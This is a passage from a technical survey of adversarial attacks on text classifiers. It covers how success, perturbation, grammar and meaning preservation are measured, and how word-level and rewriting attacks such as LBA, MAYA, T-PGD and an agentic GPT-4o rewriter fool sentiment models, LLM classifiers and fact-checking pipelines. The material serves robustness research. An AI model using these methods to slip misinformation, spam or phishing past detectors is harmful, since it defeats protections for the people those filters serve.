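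Even under a query cap, an average perturbation rate can mislead. Against WordCNN on Yelp with 1,000 queries, VIWHard changed 2.4% of words and HQA-Attack 3.7%, but VIWHard succeeded on only 18.6% of reviews, compared with 81.4% for HQA-Attack. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in weakened versions of OASIS, some of which changed fewer words because they succeeded only on texts that were easy to attack. Comparing only the texts on which both attacks succeed would show which one makes smaller changes.

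### Short and long texts

The table gives the largest number of replacements that three rules allow in texts of different lengths.

| Words in the text | Less than 10% | At most 10% | At most 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 43 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 152 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| 215 | 21 | 21 | 53 |

Zhu and colleagues use the first rule and Chen and colleagues use the second. This difference doubles the number of permitted replacements in a 20-word review but does not change it for the three longer texts in the table.

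Longer texts allow more replacements but take more queries to search. TextHoaxer's results against DistilBERT show both effects. With 100 queries, Liang and colleagues report 20.0% success on SST-2 and 7.0% on Yelp, whose reviews are longer. With 1,000 queries, Chen and colleagues report 36.6% on SST-2 and 63.8% on Yelp. The two papers use different models and rules, but short and long texts clearly need to be compared at more than one query budget.

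Dividing the query budget by the text length makes such comparisons easier. The three MR budgets in the LBA paper give 2.5 to 7.5 queries per word, and the IMDB budgets give 1.9 to 4.7. LBA's advantage is largest on the long texts. With the smallest budget on IMDB, LBA changed 4.2% of the words (about nine in a 215-word review), while TextHoaxer changed 14.1% (about 30). The corresponding figures on MR are three words and four.

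Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gain to LBA's ability to sample combinations of positions. Another possible reason is that the older attacks use many queries restoring words one at a time, so on a long review they run out before refining the remaining replacements.

Length also matters for score-based attacks. Maheshwary and colleagues measured queries on Yelp reviews of different lengths and found that their method, which doesn't delete every word in turn, was twice as fast as TextFooler on reviews longer than 250 words.

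### What a report of results should state

Someone reading a published success rate needs enough information to tell which texts count and how much effort went into each. A report should therefore state:

- the cap on the perturbation rate, whether a text exactly at the cap passes, and whether the same cap applied to every attack;
- the minimum semantic similarity, the encoder, and whether the comparison covers the whole text or only a window around each replacement;
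- the query budget per text, and whether it includes initialisation and the first query that checks the original label;
- the number of texts sampled and the number the classifier first labelled correctly, with the success rate calculated from the second number;
- whether the average number of queries includes failed attacks.

A single pair of success and perturbation rates still hides most of the trade-off. It is better to report success as a function of both limits. Let N be the number of correctly classified texts. For text i, let rᵢ(B) be the lowest perturbation rate among the adversarial texts found within B queries that also meet the similarity threshold, or infinity if there are none. The success rate for a budget B and a cap c is then

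S(B, c) = (number of texts with rᵢ(B) ≤ c) / N.

The success rate under a cap on the perturbation rate can't fall when the cap is raised. It also can't fall when the query budget B is raised, provided the attack continues from where it would have stopped. Guo and colleagues plot the share of adversarial texts below each perturbation rate, but only for their smallest budgets. Multiplying that share by the uncapped success rate gives the success rate under the corresponding cap.

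For attacks such as HLBB and LeapAttack, a tester can get the whole set of curves from one run at the largest budget. The attack records the label, the number of changed words and the similarity after each query, so the tester can later apply any smaller budget or any cap without further queries. PivotAttack needs a separate run for each budget, because the budget determines how it divides its queries and how many changes it allows.

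Reported success rates should also come with a margin of error. With 1,000 texts and a success rate near 40%, the 95% margin is about three percentage points. With the 268 IMDB reviews and a rate of 87.3%, it is about four. Testing two attacks on the same texts allows a more precise comparison, because the tester can count the texts on which only one succeeds.

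## Checking that the output is grammatical and means the same

Guo and colleagues published an example of adversarial text that they present as fluent. The original restaurant review praises service that is "almost always top notch". They used LBA to change "notch" to "buttocks" and replace one other word, and LLaMA 2's label went from positive to negative. This is an excellent result by the previous section's measures, because only two words changed in a long review.

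Other attacks on the same review replaced "notch" with "gouge", "crack" and "furrows", all of which could describe a notch cut into wood. The phrase stays grammatical each time because a noun has replaced a noun. LanguageTool, the rule-based grammar checker, probably wouldn't flag "buttocks" even though it makes the phrase nonsense, because the word is spelled correctly and no nearby verb or article has to agree with it.

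### What the error counts mean

Papers count grammatical errors in different ways. Morris and colleagues report the share of adversarial texts in which LanguageTool finds more errors than in the original. For TextFooler, the share was 28.3% on MR and 61.2% on Yelp. This measure is hard to compare across datasets because longer texts have more changed words and so more chances of an added error.

The LBA paper reports much smaller numbers. With 100 queries per MR review, the "increase in grammatical errors" was 1.22% for LBA and 1.52% for HQA-Attack. Guo and colleagues define this measure as the percentage of increased mistakes compared with the original text, which could mean either a relative increase or new errors per 100 words.

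The second meaning fits better. Guo and colleagues report an increase of about 1% for TextFooler on MR, while Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler adds at least one error to 28.3% of reviews. For that to be a relative increase of 1%, the average original review would need about 28 errors, but these reviews have only 20 words.

On that reading, LBA adds about one error for every four 20-word reviews (0.24 per review). On Yelp, with 400 queries, its rate of 0.79% means 1.2 new errors per review.

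Dividing the grammar score by the share of words changed gives the number of errors per replacement. With the middle query budgets, every hard-label attack in the LBA paper, including LBA, makes between 8 and 13 errors per 100 changed words on MR, Yelp and IMDB. LBA's grammar scores are better on these datasets because it changes fewer words. AG News is the only dataset where it also makes fewer errors per change, at 3.5 per 100 compared with about 6 or 7 for the other attacks. LBA also uses LanguageTool to guide its search, so a good LanguageTool score is weaker evidence of grammatical output for LBA than for an attack that doesn't use the tool.

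Liang and colleagues checked grammar only for attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews.

| Attack | Grammatical error rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TextHacker | 0.27 | 99.4 |
| PivotAttack | 0.31 | 99.5 |
| LimeAttack | 0.34 | 99.3 |
| HLBB | 0.41 | 99.4 |
| LeapAttack | 0.55 | 99.3 |
| TextHoaxer | 0.73 | 99.4 |

Liang and colleagues claim that PivotAttack produces higher-quality text, but TextHacker has the lower error rate. They leave HyGloadAttack out of the comparison, although it matched PivotAttack's success rate on this dataset. They also don't give the unit of the error rate or say whether they subtracted errors already in the originals. The similarity scores are almost identical, as one would expect when an attack changes one to five words in a 133-word review. No attack succeeded on more than a tenth of these reviews, so the table covers only those that were easiest to attack and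 is little evidence of the quality of PivotAttack's texts when more changes are necessary.

### What perplexity adds

Perplexity can catch awkward wording that breaks no rule, and a language model would probably assign "top buttocks" a very low probability. But the score for a whole text mixes grammar, word frequency and style. On MR with 100 queries, GPT-2 perplexity was 207 for LBA's texts and 213 for those of TextBugger, a score-based attack that also misspells words. The two sets of texts would seem almost equally fluent from perplexity alone, but LanguageTool detected five times as many new errors in TextBugger's.

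Guo and colleagues give no perplexity for the unaltered texts, so we don't know how much the attack reduced fluency. With the smallest budgets, the perplexity of LBA's texts was 293 on AG News and 90 on IMDB. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the attack's effect, because news items and film reviews probably differed in perplexity before the attack too, and LBA changed a much larger share of the words in the news items. Perplexity also doesn't detect changes of meaning that leave the text fluent, as when TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review.

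### Asking readers

Readers can judge whether a text still fits its label, keeps its original meaning, is grammatical and looks altered. Their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call texts similar if only a few words differ, even when those words reverse the meaning. They suggest asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. For grammar, they prefer an automatic checker, but if people do the checking, they suggest showing both versions and asking whether the changes introduced errors.

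Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, put these questions to 378 people. The texts were at most 50 words long, and the altered ones came from nine score-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each person saw altered and unaltered texts in random order, and the unaltered texts provided a baseline that many other studies lack.

| Readers' judgement | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
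|---|---|---|
| Gave the original label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

The paper reports that readers disagreed with the original label of 28.1% of adversarial texts. They also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The results varied widely by attack. Readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered texts. For BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, the figure was only 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

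Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across eight levels of change, with up to 40% of words changed for most attacks, so heavily altered texts are probably more common in their sample than in an attack's normal output. Texts with more changed words were less clear and looked more suspicious, but readers were no less likely to give them the original label. Lowering the perturbation rate, as most hard-label attacks try to do, may therefore make a text less conspicuous without making it more valid.

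Readers said the attack had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of the texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Some readers may have called odd word choices grammatical errors, but LanguageTool also misses many wrong verb forms. Either way, a low LanguageTool count doesn't mean readers will find the text grammatical.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammatical errors don't make a text look artificial, because readers seemed to suspect texts with errors less often (44.6%) than texts without them (73.0%). But they may have swapped the two groups. Their questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means the text has no errors. If the "yes" and "no" in their table answer this question, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of the texts without them.

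The same mistake would explain two other odd results. The more errors an attack's texts seemed to contain, the fewer readers said it had added, with a correlation of −0.91 across the nine attacks. Readers also seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more. The 40.6% figure comes from a separate question, so it isn't affected.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports much worse results from a more recent test. Human judges found that only 7% of the attack's texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, even though the attack had done well on automatic measures. The attack removes words as well as replacing them, and it takes replacements from a masked language model, which may suggest opposites. Nearly all the judged texts were fact-checking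 items aimed at an adversarially trained classifier, so these results may be worse than the attack's average.

### People and algorithms given the same task

If an attack produces poor texts, the algorithm may be at fault, or replacing single words may be too restrictive. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to carry out the attack. Forty-three online workers each received four IMDB reviews, and 170 reviews in total were usable. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

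After each change, the workers saw the classifier's confidence and colours marking the words that most affected its prediction, so they had more information than a hard-label attacker. They changed the label 86% of the time in a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, and 49% of the time with the rules.

Other people then rated the texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment and naturalness, with three or four ratings per text on average. The table compares the workers with four score-based attacks on the same reviews. SememePSO chooses replacement words that share units of meaning with the originals and searches among them with a particle swarm.

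| Source of the text | Label changed | Original sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness | Texts with more LanguageTool errors | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

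The sentiment column covers texts that changed the label. The naturalness and query columns cover only those that also kept the original sentiment. The error column covers all reviews, including failed attacks.

People were surprisingly bad at preserving sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid adversarial text for about 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. These figures are approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3. The colouring may have led the workers to change the words that carried the opinion.

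The texts people wrote weren't clearly more natural than the algorithms' either, since none of the differences in naturalness was statistically significant for successful attacks. People did need far fewer queries, although Mozes and colleagues didn't count those needed to colour the words. The algorithms also kept searching on difficult reviews for much longer than a person would.

LanguageTool's error counts don't match the naturalness ratings. BAE added errors to 92.4% of the reviews and TextFooler to 56.5%, but BAE's successful texts lost only 0.20 points for naturalness, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler's. In one review, BAE changed "dullest movies" to "liest movies", probably by inserting a fragment from BERT's vocabulary, and the text still scored 3.7 out of 5. The unaltered reviews averaged 10.8 errors each, so readers of this kind of text may not notice one or two more.

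In the same review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which turns an insult into praise. Readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it was. Checking the label can therefore miss a sentence whose meaning has been reversed in a long review, which may be why BAE did so much better here than on the short texts of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

### How readers and GPT-4o judged LBA

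Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts that each attack produced against BERT with the smallest query budgets, and to say whether it fully understood them. They also asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts per attack from MR and IMDB, produced with the middle budgets of 100 and 700 queries. Each cell with two figures gives LBA first, then HLBB.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered texts | GPT-4o gave the original label | GPT-4o fully understood | Volunteers gave the original label |
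|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2%, 60.6% | 38.0%, 28.4% | 70.4%, 62.8% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4%, 79.0% | 15.5%, 9.7% | not tested |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7%, 92.6% | 32.4%, 15.6% | not tested |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9%, 61.0% | 68.0%, 32.2% | 90.6%, 64.4% |

LBA had the best score in every column, though sometimes by a small margin. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's MR texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's. Among the volunteers, LBA was 2.9 percentage points ahead of LeapAttack on MR, or one or two texts in 50.

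On AG News, GPT-4o identified the topic of LBA's texts almost as often as that of the originals, but fully understood fewer than one in six. A news item can still be clearly about sport even when its sentences no longer make sense. Checking the label is therefore a much weaker test for topic than for sentiment, which a single word may decide.

A language model can rate thousands of texts cheaply, and *Q-FAKER* (2025), which used both ChatGPT and four human raters, cites the suggestion that language models can be more reliable raters than people. However, a model that attacks can fool may not judge them reliably. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues succeeded against GPT-4o itself on 71.7% of MR reviews. When GPT-4o gives an altered review the wrong label, the meaning may have changed, or the replacement may have fooled GPT-4o too. The volunteers' similar result on MR suggests that the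 meaning often changed.

The volunteers in the HQA-Attack paper gave the original label to 87.4% of that attack's MR texts, compared with 65.2% for the same attack in the LBA paper. The first group judged texts made with 1,000 queries and the second group judged texts made with 100, so the second group saw more changed words. The two groups also consisted of different people and judged different reviews.

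### What this does to a success rate

With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LBA has a success rate of 93.6%, but some of these successes change the review's meaning. The simplest way to correct for this is to multiply the rate by 70.4%, the share of sampled adversarial texts that volunteers labelled correctly, which gives 65.9%. This assumes that the 50 sampled texts are typical, that readers would have labelled every unaltered review correctly, and that they always give the wrong label when the attack has changed the meaning.

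The last two assumptions are doubtful. Let v be the share of successful texts that keep their meaning, and let h be how often readers give such texts the original label. If they give it to spoiled texts with probability s, the overall share a is

a = vh + (1 − v)s, so v = (a − s) / (h − s).

Here a is 0.704. Guo and colleagues didn't have the volunteers label unaltered reviews, so h is unknown. The table sets h to either 100% or the 88.8% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found with other readers and partly different texts.

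| Readers' accuracy on unaltered reviews (h) | Label given to spoiled texts | Texts that keep their meaning (v) | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | always wrong | 70.4% | 65.9% |
| 88.8% | always wrong | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| 100% | a guess | 40.8% | 38.2% |
| 88.8% | a guess | 52.6% | 49.2% |

The corrected rate could be anywhere from 38% to 74%, even before allowing for the small sample. If many spoiled texts are nonsense, it is more realistic to assume that the volunteers guessed on them and that some of their correct answers were luck. Asking the same volunteers to label the 50 original reviews would have measured h, and letting them answer "can't tell" would have reduced the guessing.

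Requiring texts to be fully understandable lowers the rate further. With 50 queries, LBA's success rate on MR is 90.7%, but GPT-4o rated only 38.0% of the results fully understandable, which leaves a combined rate of 34.5%. The same calculation gives 12.1% on AG News. These figures could be too harsh, because GPT-4o did not rate the unaltered texts. MR reviews are often fragments, and news items are often compressed. If only half of the originals were rated fully understandable, the attack would account for much less of the loss in understandability.

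### Whether ungrammatical examples count

Researchers generally agree that a text reveals no weakness in the classifier if its meaning has changed so much that the new label is correct. They disagree about texts that are clumsy or ungrammatical but still understandable.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that texts with invalid words or faulty syntax are unlikely to succeed against a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. It considers such texts useful only for making a model more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue similarly that fake news or a phishing email must convince a human reader after it gets past the classifier, so the attack fails if the wording makes the reader suspicious.

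Other researchers doubt that this applies to security in general. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether small or unnoticeable changes correspond to real threats, and asks researchers to state what their work is for. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) challenge the imperceptibility requirement for text and propose a benchmark built from security tasks. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can read it.

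Spam seems to be the clearest case for the looser view, since a spammer may need only a few recipients to understand the offer and can tolerate bad grammar. But *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detectors for text messages, still requires that an altered message keep its meaning and that the recipient not notice the change.

The looser view is more convincing for spam and abuse, where a filter has failed if it lets through a clumsy but readable message. The strict view suits fake reviews and phishing better, because they depend on trust. "Top buttocks" is hard to defend under either view, although a reader could probably guess from the rest of the review that the service was good. A tester can report one figure for texts that readers understand and label as before, and a second, lower figure for texts that they also take to be unaltered.

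The survey's exception for training has limited support. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data for MR, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding 825 examples from their stricter attack raised it slightly. Neither set made the model noticeably more robust.

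## Rewriting phrases and sentences instead of swapping words

Replacing one word often forces a change elsewhere in the sentence. For example, replacing "rise" with "surge" in "the recent rise of food prices" also requires changing "of" to "in". A word-level attack has to find the two changes separately, and the text is awkward until it has found both. A language model that rewrites the whole phrase will usually produce "surge in" at once, because it has learned which words go together. Some researchers gave up replacing single words because a language model gets most of the grammar right, including agreement and word order. But a rewritten phrase can also drop or add a detail, so meaning becomes harder to check than grammar.

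### MAYA: units of several sizes

MAYA, which Chen, Su and Wei (2021) introduced in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, can change a word, a phrase or the whole sentence. A parser first divides the sentence into nested phrases. In the film review used earlier, these would include "a truly lovely ending" and "with a truly lovely ending". Paraphrasing programs then rewrite the phrases one at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. One of these programs translates the phrase into another language and back. MAYA discards a rewrite if LanguageTool finds more errors in it than in the original, and gives priority to rewrites that stay close to the original meaning. It also masks each word in turn and has a masked language model fill the gap.

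The basic version of MAYA is score-based. It queries the victim model with every candidate and continues from the one that lowers the model's confidence most. To save queries, Chen, Su and Wei trained an agent to predict this choice. The agent is a BERT model that scores each candidate paired with the original text. They trained it by behaviour cloning, running MAYA on a local classifier with the same architecture as the victim and teaching the agent to pick the candidates that MAYA picked. During training, the agent's own choice determines the next text, so it also learns what to do after a mistake.

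In the label-only version, the attack submits only the agent's top-ranked candidate. If this is a rewritten phrase and the label stays correct, the attack continues from the new text. If it is a masked word, the attack tries up to ten replacements. If none changes the label, it keeps the one that makes the text least similar to the original, deliberately giving up some meaning because a less similar text is more likely to be misclassified.

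The table gives the label-only results against BERT, with perplexity as the third figure in each cell.

| Dataset | MAYA's agent: success, queries, perplexity | HLBB: success, queries, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.9%, 22, 440 | 81.8%, 7,461, 747 |
| MNLI | 76.0%, 28, 742 | 75.9%, 6,133, 2,334 |
| AG News | 80.6%, 65, 247 | 57.3%, 8,883, 360 |

The difference in queries is less impressive than it looks because MAYA's agent stops at its first success, while HLBB usually changes the label of a short review within 50 queries and uses its remaining queries to improve the text.

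Phrases also contributed less than the design suggests. In score-based tests against BERT on SST-2, MAYA succeeded on 98.8% of sentences when it could change words, phrases and whole sentences, but on 51.9% with phrases alone and 12.9% with whole sentences alone. BERT-Attack, which replaces only words, succeeded on 90.4%. About two-thirds of the units MAYA changed on SST-2 were single words. Grammar did improve, with 13.7% fewer LanguageTool errors in the phrase-only texts than in the originals, compared with 15.3% more in BERT-Attack's. However, MAYA had already used LanguageTool to filter its candidates.

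An example in the MAYA paper shows that a grammar checker can't detect a change in meaning. In a news item about college basketball, a team is about to welcome the Wolf Pack "to Allen Fieldhouse". The altered version replaces that phrase with "to the semifinals". The new sentence is grammatical, but it names a stage of a tournament instead of an arena.

Chen, Su and Wei asked people to rate only the score-based version. Raters gave the correct label to 84% of 100 altered SST-2 sentences and 88% of 100 unaltered ones. For naturalness, they scored the altered sentences 3.96 out of 5 and the unaltered ones 4.24.

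### T-PGD: changing a local model's representation

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, adapted a gradient attack on images to text. Their attack, T-PGD, runs on a local BERT model that has learned the same kind of task as the victim. It adds a small change δ to the vectors that represent the text and passes the result through some of BERT's layers. BERT's word-prediction layer then turns the vector at each position back into a word. After each attempt, the attack updates the change:

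δᵢ = Proj(δᵢ₋₁ + αg/‖g‖).

Here g is the gradient of the local model's loss, α is the step length, and Proj keeps the total change within a fixed distance of the original. A single step may be too short to change any word, but the next step starts from the shifted vectors, so small steps add up until a word changes. This avoids the rounding problem described earlier.

The loss is L = L₁ + βL₂, where L₁ measures the local model's classification error and L₂ how much the decoded text differs from the original. Because β is negative, raising L increases L₁ while keeping L₂ low. Removing L₂ raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 97% to 100%, but lowered semantic similarity from 0.92 to 0.79.

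T-PGD uses the victim's labels only to decide when to stop, so it is a transfer attack with repeated checks, like SEP-Attack. It submits a text only if it is more similar to the original than every earlier candidate. (Taken literally, the published rule would block all further queries once a step had reproduced the original exactly, so the code presumably handles that case differently.)

Against XLNet, a language model from about the same time as BERT, T-PGD succeeded on 97.3% of SST-2 sentences with an average of 211 queries. A version with fewer steps reached 89.3% with about 90 queries. The local model didn't have to be trained on the victim's training data. When Yuan and colleagues trained it on IMDB reviews instead of SST-2, success against BERT fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%.

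T-PGD still works one position at a time, so Yuan and colleagues could report a perturbation rate (14.8% against XLNet). It also lacks the grammatical benefit of writing a phrase as a unit. Three judges scored grammar and fluency at 3.52 out of 5 for T-PGD, 3.41 for BERT-Attack and 4.63 for unaltered sentences. They gave the original label to 68% of T-PGD's texts and 92% of the unaltered ones, although the average similarity was about 0.9.

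### Whole rewrites and smaller edits

Larger language models can rewrite a full sentence at once, but they tend to change more than the attack needs. The food-price example comes from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024). Its attack, TREPAT, is score-based, but the paper directly compares submitting whole rewrites with splitting each rewrite into separate edits and adding them gradually. The table shows the share of labels changed and the semantic similarity for BERT classifiers with a limit of 50 queries.

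| Task | Whole rewrites | Separate edits | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in single sentences | 56.3%, 0.54 | 38.7%, 0.71 | 34.6%, 0.72 |
| Checking a claim against evidence | 64.4%, 0.73 | 44.4%, 0.82 | 30.9%, 0.76 |
| Partisan news articles | 30.0%, 0.90 | 18.5%, 0.94 | 0% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it ranks words by deleting them one at a time. The articles average 709 words, so it used up all 50 queries on the ranking.

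Whole rewrites changed more labels in all three tasks but were less similar to the originals. Splitting the rewrites into separate edits keeps more of the original wording, but edits that were correct in the generator's sentence may not fit together elsewhere. One altered article contained "sincerely-held belief beliefs". The generators also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, some of which strayed too far from the original to be usable.

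Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-level attack. Where they had a clear preference, they chose TREPAT for preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and for naturalness in only 40% to 59%. Rewriting therefore did better on meaning than on naturalness, although meaning is supposed to be its weak point. However, the word-level attacks it was compared with preserved meaning poorly, making changes such as replacing the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward".

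### Ten yes-or-no answers from a fact-checking pipeline

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting with labels alone. Its targets were fact-checking pipelines, which look up evidence for a claim and then judge whether the evidence supports it. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack receives only the pipeline's true-or-false verdict and can submit up to ten versions of each claim. Both models were GPT-4o, which was well behind the leading systems by 2026.

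The claims came from a set of 500 political statements. ICL and Verifact are research systems that use web search and a language model, Sonar is a commercial search model, and ClaimBuster is an older system that matches keywords.

| Pipeline | Accuracy before the attack | Success with fixed instructions | Success with revised instructions | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
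| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

The 97% against ClaimBuster includes cases where the system answered that it did not have enough information. In those cases the rewrite prevented a verdict but didn't make a false claim pass as true.

The word-level attacks needed confidence scores, which the pipelines don't provide, so they ran against a substitute classifier and relied on transfer. They also had only ten queries each. If that limit applied to the substitute, TextFooler could not have finished ranking the words of a typical claim. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Contrary to their argument, their version with fixed instructions can't separate the benefit of rewriting from that of direct access, because it also queries the pipeline directly. A fairer baseline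 would be a hard-label word attack, such as LimeAttack or LBA, with the same ten queries.

Chance may also explain part of the success, because a pipeline that combines live search with a language model may not always give the same answer. If it mislabelled an unaltered claim in 2% of submissions, ten submissions would produce at least one error for 18% of claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Resubmitting the original claims ten times would measure this effect, but the study reports no such test.

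The margins of error are also slightly too narrow. Bethany and colleagues calculate them for 500 claims, but a rate of 19.95% can't come from 500 claims. It matches 86 of the 431 claims that Sonar initially classified correctly. When calculated from the claims each pipeline initially classified correctly, the margins for the three modern pipelines are roughly 4 to 5 percentage points.

About 85% of the statements were false, and the study doesn't report success separately for true and false claims. These rates can differ greatly. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 paraphrase personal stories to mislead a classifier that separates true stories from invented ones. With up to ten attempts and access to the classifier's confidence, Llama made 90.6% of invented stories pass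 as true but only 4.2% of true stories pass as invented. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions.

### What to measure instead of the perturbation rate

TREPAT's generator rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." Seven of the 11 words differ when compared position by position, a rate of 64%. Aligning the two sentences first gives six edits, or 55%. Both rates exceed a 25% cap on changed words, although the meaning is almost the same. Changing only "rise" to "fall" would stay under the cap at 9%, but it reverses the claim.

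Some evaluations use character edit distance instead, but this has the same problem. The successful rewrites in the fact-checking study were 70 to 86 character edits away from claims that averaged 103 characters. TREPAT's main score multiplies success by both semantic and character similarity, so a faithful paraphrase scores lower for using different words.

Perplexity is no better as a check on naturalness. It averaged 207 for the original claims and between 73 and 111 for the successful rewrites, which would make the rewrites more fluent than the human-written claims. Language models give low perplexity to text like their own output, so a low score is weak evidence that a reader would find the rewrite natural.

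To check meaning and coherence, Bethany and colleagues require a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.61 and a BERTScore of at least 0.77. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. A rewrite must also pass a check with GPT-4o that its main assertion is unchanged, and one with the smaller GPT-4o mini that it is coherent. The thresholds come from three people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 1.0 for coherence but 0.61 for meaning, so even people often disagreed about whether a rewrite said the same thing.

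Nobody checked the rewrites that fooled the pipelines, and these are more likely than others to have changed the meaning. Suppose 10% of the rewrites that pass the checks have changed the meaning. If the pipeline's verdict changes for half of those and for 5% of the faithful ones, every 100 rewrites produce 5 false successes and 4.5 real ones. GPT-4o also both writes and judges the rewrites, so it may miss the same distinctions twice.

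Other work gives little reason to trust automatic similarity measures on their own. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls measuring sentence similarity an open problem and recalculates success rates after people have rated the texts. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) presents the evaluation framework that TREPAT uses and acknowledges that the framework assumes a very similar text keeps its label. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion report that automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement in the competition described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

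Pfründer and colleagues checked more directly by asking 349 people whether each story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original, with unaltered stories included for comparison. The language model's rewrites were rated no worse than the originals, but the human rewrites were rated worse, and the researchers removed the 70 with the lowest ratings. Comparing a story with a short summary can't catch every changed detail, so this method suits a long story better than a factual claim in which one number or name may decide the verdict.

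### Fewer queries, more computation

Rewriting phrases and sentences shifts much of the computation from the victim model to the attacker. The query counts below come from different victim models and tasks, so they show only roughly how many queries these attacks need.

| Attack | Queries to the victim | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| MAYA's agent | 22 on average for BERT on SST-2 | Training the agent on a local classifier, then parsing and paraphrasing each text |
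| T-PGD | 211 on average for XLNet on SST-2, or about 90 with fewer steps | Repeated gradient calculations on a local BERT model |
| Bethany and colleagues | At most 10 per claim | Up to about 40 language-model calls |

The last figure counts four calls per attempt: one to rewrite the claim, two to check it and one to revise the instructions. Bethany and colleagues put the cost at $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and the time at 45 to 90 seconds. At a success rate of 20%, each successful rewrite costs $1.50 to $2.50, not including pay for anyone who checks its meaning. The first four attempts produced 60% to 75% of the successes.

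This tradeoff can be worthwhile when the victim model is slow, expensive to query or has a strict query limit. If the classifier runs on the tester's own machine, a hundred extra queries take very little time, and a word-level attack will usually need less computation overall.

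## Testing deployed classifiers and acting on the result

The attacks described so far assume that the victim model always gives the same text the same label, and that the label comes from a known list. Small classifiers usually meet both conditions, but a language model used as a classifier may not meet either, so a tester first has to find out how reliable a single answer is.

### Labels that vary between identical queries

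A language model picks each word of its answer partly at random, so it can label a borderline review positive on one query and negative on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1 for LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, which removes most but not all of the variation.

Suppose the model returns its usual label for a text on 90% of queries, and that the queries are independent. The tester can submit the text several times and take the majority label. With five repeats, the majority is wrong if at least three answers are wrong, which has a probability of

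10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The table shows how repeating queries affects a budget of 100 queries. The last column assumes that none of the altered texts changes the model's usual label, so every success is false.

| Queries per text | Chance that the majority label is wrong | Texts covered by 100 queries | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | over 99.9% |
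| 3 | 2.8% | 33 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 20 | 16% |
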